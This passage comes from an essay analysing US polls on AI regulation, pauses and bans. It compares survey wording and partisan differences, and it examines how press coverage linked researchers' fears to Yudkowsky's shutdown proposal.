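| Standards first, unsure about the rest | 7 | Standards | Not sure | Standards |
| No rules, standards, ban | 8 | Standards | No rules | No rules |
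| Unsure throughout | 13 | Not sure | Not sure | Not sure |

The 42 voters who rank standards first and a ban second decide the outcome. A pollster who offers them only a ban or no rules will count them as supporters of a ban, although they prefer standards.

Data for Progress asked about the Sanders–Casar bill by itself, so respondents presumably compared it with the status quo of few federal rules for advanced AI in the United States. The 68% support it found is close to the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation. Support would probably be lower if the alternative were mandatory standards, though it is hard to say by how much. The AI Policy Institute also asked about banning local data centres, and support fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres without AI rules to data centres with them. Support for the bill would be roughly 49%, just short of a majority,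 if it fell by the same 19 points, and roughly 26% if it fell by 42 points, as support for the ban on more powerful AI did.

The two proposals also differ in what would end the restriction. The bill would halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had established rules, so a voter who wants standards could see the pause as a way to get them. The AI Policy Institute's ban would last until research proved more powerful systems safe, which could take far longer. Voters also had to choose that ban instead of standards. Only the bill contains a permanent prohibition, but it applies to superintelligence, defined as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut it down, and few people are likely to want such AI. In the June survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Many of them must also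 have preferred standards to a ban on AI more powerful than today's.

### How many people would stop development

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and more think so than in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* gives results for February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults that AP-NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. AP-NORC is a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

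| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, ignoring "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 3% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported | 65% |

The last column makes the surveys easier to compare, though their wording still differs. There is no sign in it that the share of people who think AI is moving too fast rose between February and September 2026, despite the breach at Hugging Face and the executives' calls for pacing.

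Democrats and Republicans differ more over the speed of AI development than over whether to regulate it. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation. Liberals and conservatives have also moved further apart in their fear of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

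Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those respondents, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". A CBS News poll published earlier that month seems to have found a similar preference, since the headline of *Will AI harm humans?* says that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

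Support for a shutdown like Yudkowsky's is probably lower than the 30%, because the halt in that question covered only American companies and would end once safety could be evaluated, which some developers would argue is already possible. The ban that 21% preferred to standards in June had a stricter condition, but it was also temporary. Together, the two polls suggest that between a fifth and a third of Americans would choose some kind of halt when a milder restriction is available.

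In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 43% were concerned but did not choose a halt. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports 54% from an earlier Quinnipiac question about whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. The two figures do not show a rise in fear, because people can worry about a possibility that they do not expect.

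Support for regulation was stronger. Quinnipiac University found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) adds that 81% put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% did the reverse. Judging by these figures, public opinion seems closer to the incremental position combined with pacing than to a shutdown.

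People also want slower development for reasons that have little to do with alignment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared that driverless trucks would take his job. A halt to training would not help him much if existing systems could already drive.

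The Future of Life Institute (2025) found similar overlaps. Nearly three-quarters of American adults in its survey supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. If the same people answered both questions, at least nearly 40% must have supported both. Those respondents may have wanted a pause followed by regulated development, or may not have noticed a conflict.

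Pollsters have paid much less attention to international enforcement. The closest result comes from an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, reported by TIME. Half of voters thought the United States should use its lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and tough testing requirements, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option combines a very ambitious goal with fairly moderate methods, and does not mention military strikes. None of these polls shows whether Americans would accept a risk of war to enforce a ban.

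### What people think researchers want

None of these polls seems to have asked what people believe AI researchers want, or whether they had heard of Yudkowsky or his proposal. High support for a pause doesn't answer either question. For example, it doesn't show how many of the 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar bill thought that most researchers agreed with them.

Bullock and colleagues come closest to making a connection with Yudkowsky, whom they cite as an example of the 2023 public debate that led them to ask about extinction. Respondents, however, saw only the statement that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 47.9% agreed. The citation shows that academics associated Yudkowsky with this debate, but not that any respondent did.

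A survey could measure these beliefs quite easily. The AIMS researchers already asked people what they thought other people's attitudes were, and which AI systems they had heard of. A similar survey could ask people which policy they think most AI safety researchers favour: no special rules, compulsory testing, slower development or a worldwide halt. It would need a "don't know" option, which might well be the most common answer. It could then ask which people and proposals on a list they recognised. The list should include an invented name, because some people say they recognise every name they are shown.

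Public beliefs about what scientists recommend could affect policy. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide about the development of human-expert-level and superhuman AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. People who want scientists to decide may support whatever they believe scientists recommend. If they wrongly believe that scientists want a shutdown, they might support one for that reason, or stop trusting scientists whose advice seems extreme.

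Quinnipiac University found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The public may see a researcher who works for one of these companies as an independent expert or as an industry spokesman, so a good survey would ask about employees and academics separately.

### Yudkowsky as the face of the field

Without such a survey, the only evidence is indirect and comes from how journalists, critics and executives have portrayed the field. Most press accounts in 2023 attributed the shutdown demand to Yudkowsky himself, and so did the best-known profile of him since then. The New York Times published it in September 2025, just before his book came out, under the headline "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". The Times described him as someone who had spent two decades warning AI insiders. That description makes him important to the field but sets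 him apart from the people who build AI, and the word "prophet" does not suggest that he speaks for a scientific consensus.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, gave Yudkowsky a more central place. One of them, Matthew Barnett, had argued in his reply to Denkenberger that AI did not need special rules yet. In an essay responding to the book that November, the founders wrote that the AI safety community had no single argument or text for critics to answer, but that Yudkowsky was its central figure. He was a reasonable opponent to choose for a debate about extinction, since many people in the field learned the argument from him. But his views are a poor guide to what they want governments to do, because Karnofsky, Christiano and Hubinger all took the danger seriously and worked on scaling policies instead of a shutdown.

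In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that many people had thought soberly about AI risk for years, but that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent and called for extreme measures without enough evidence. He also described pessimists as treating a loose argument about incentives as proof of disaster. Critics replied that this misrepresented them, which is a fair objection in MIRI's case, since its leaders consider disaster highly probable rather than certain.

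Amodei's account and MacAskill's story about a potential donor both support the idea that the public took the views of the loudest people to be those of the whole field. But both are impressions, and Amodei runs a company that a shutdown would close. He also contrasted sober analysts with people who make extreme demands, which left little room for sober analysts who want a halt.

The press has also covered the shutdown position through stories about protesters. Stop AI, a group known for blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with the group. Wired's headline called him an activist. Coverage like this may lead readers to connect opposition to AI with violence, but it gives them little reason to think most researchers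 agree with the protesters.

### Coverage after Coxon's resignation

Coxon's September 2026 posts about leaving Anthropic are probably the most widely seen warning from a lab employee so far, but they cannot explain the 68% support for the Sanders–Casar bill. Data for Progress published its poll the day after he resigned, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before then.

Reporting that month mostly connected concern about AI with regulation or slower development. Ortutay and Sanders wrote that even the leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime were in place. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*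 (2026) attributes the warning that AI could destroy humanity to the industry's leaders. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, had introduced the extinction argument through Yudkowsky in 2023.

Some writers also distinguished slowing AI development from stopping it. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the AI 2027 forecast, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers thought people could delay its arrival but not prevent it. In September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

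A few articles cannot show how common these distinctions were, and some coverage still made it easy to confuse researchers' fears with support for a ban. The Common Dreams report on the Data for Progress poll, for example, quotes several current and former lab researchers between its account of the bill and Sanders's call for federal intervention. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

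None of the quoted researchers says he supports the bill. Hubinger argued for scaling policies in 2023, and Turner opposed proposals for a pause when McLean interviewed him. Either may have changed his mind since, but a reader of the article would probably assume that both favoured a pause and a ban. The article does not mention Yudkowsky or airstrikes, so the reader would at least attribute a milder policy to Hubinger and Turner than Andreessen attributed to the "doomers" in 2023.

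The word "pause" is now also used for a halt to building data centres. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) lists candidates from both parties who support a moratorium or pause on building them. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, wanted a one-year pause. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in the same state, wanted to pause both data centres and the development of AI models. A voter who hears that experts want to "pause AI" may therefore think the experts are worried about electricity bills or local construction. Pollsters who want to know whether the public has heard of Yudkowsky's proposal will have to describe it, because the name alone is now ambiguous.
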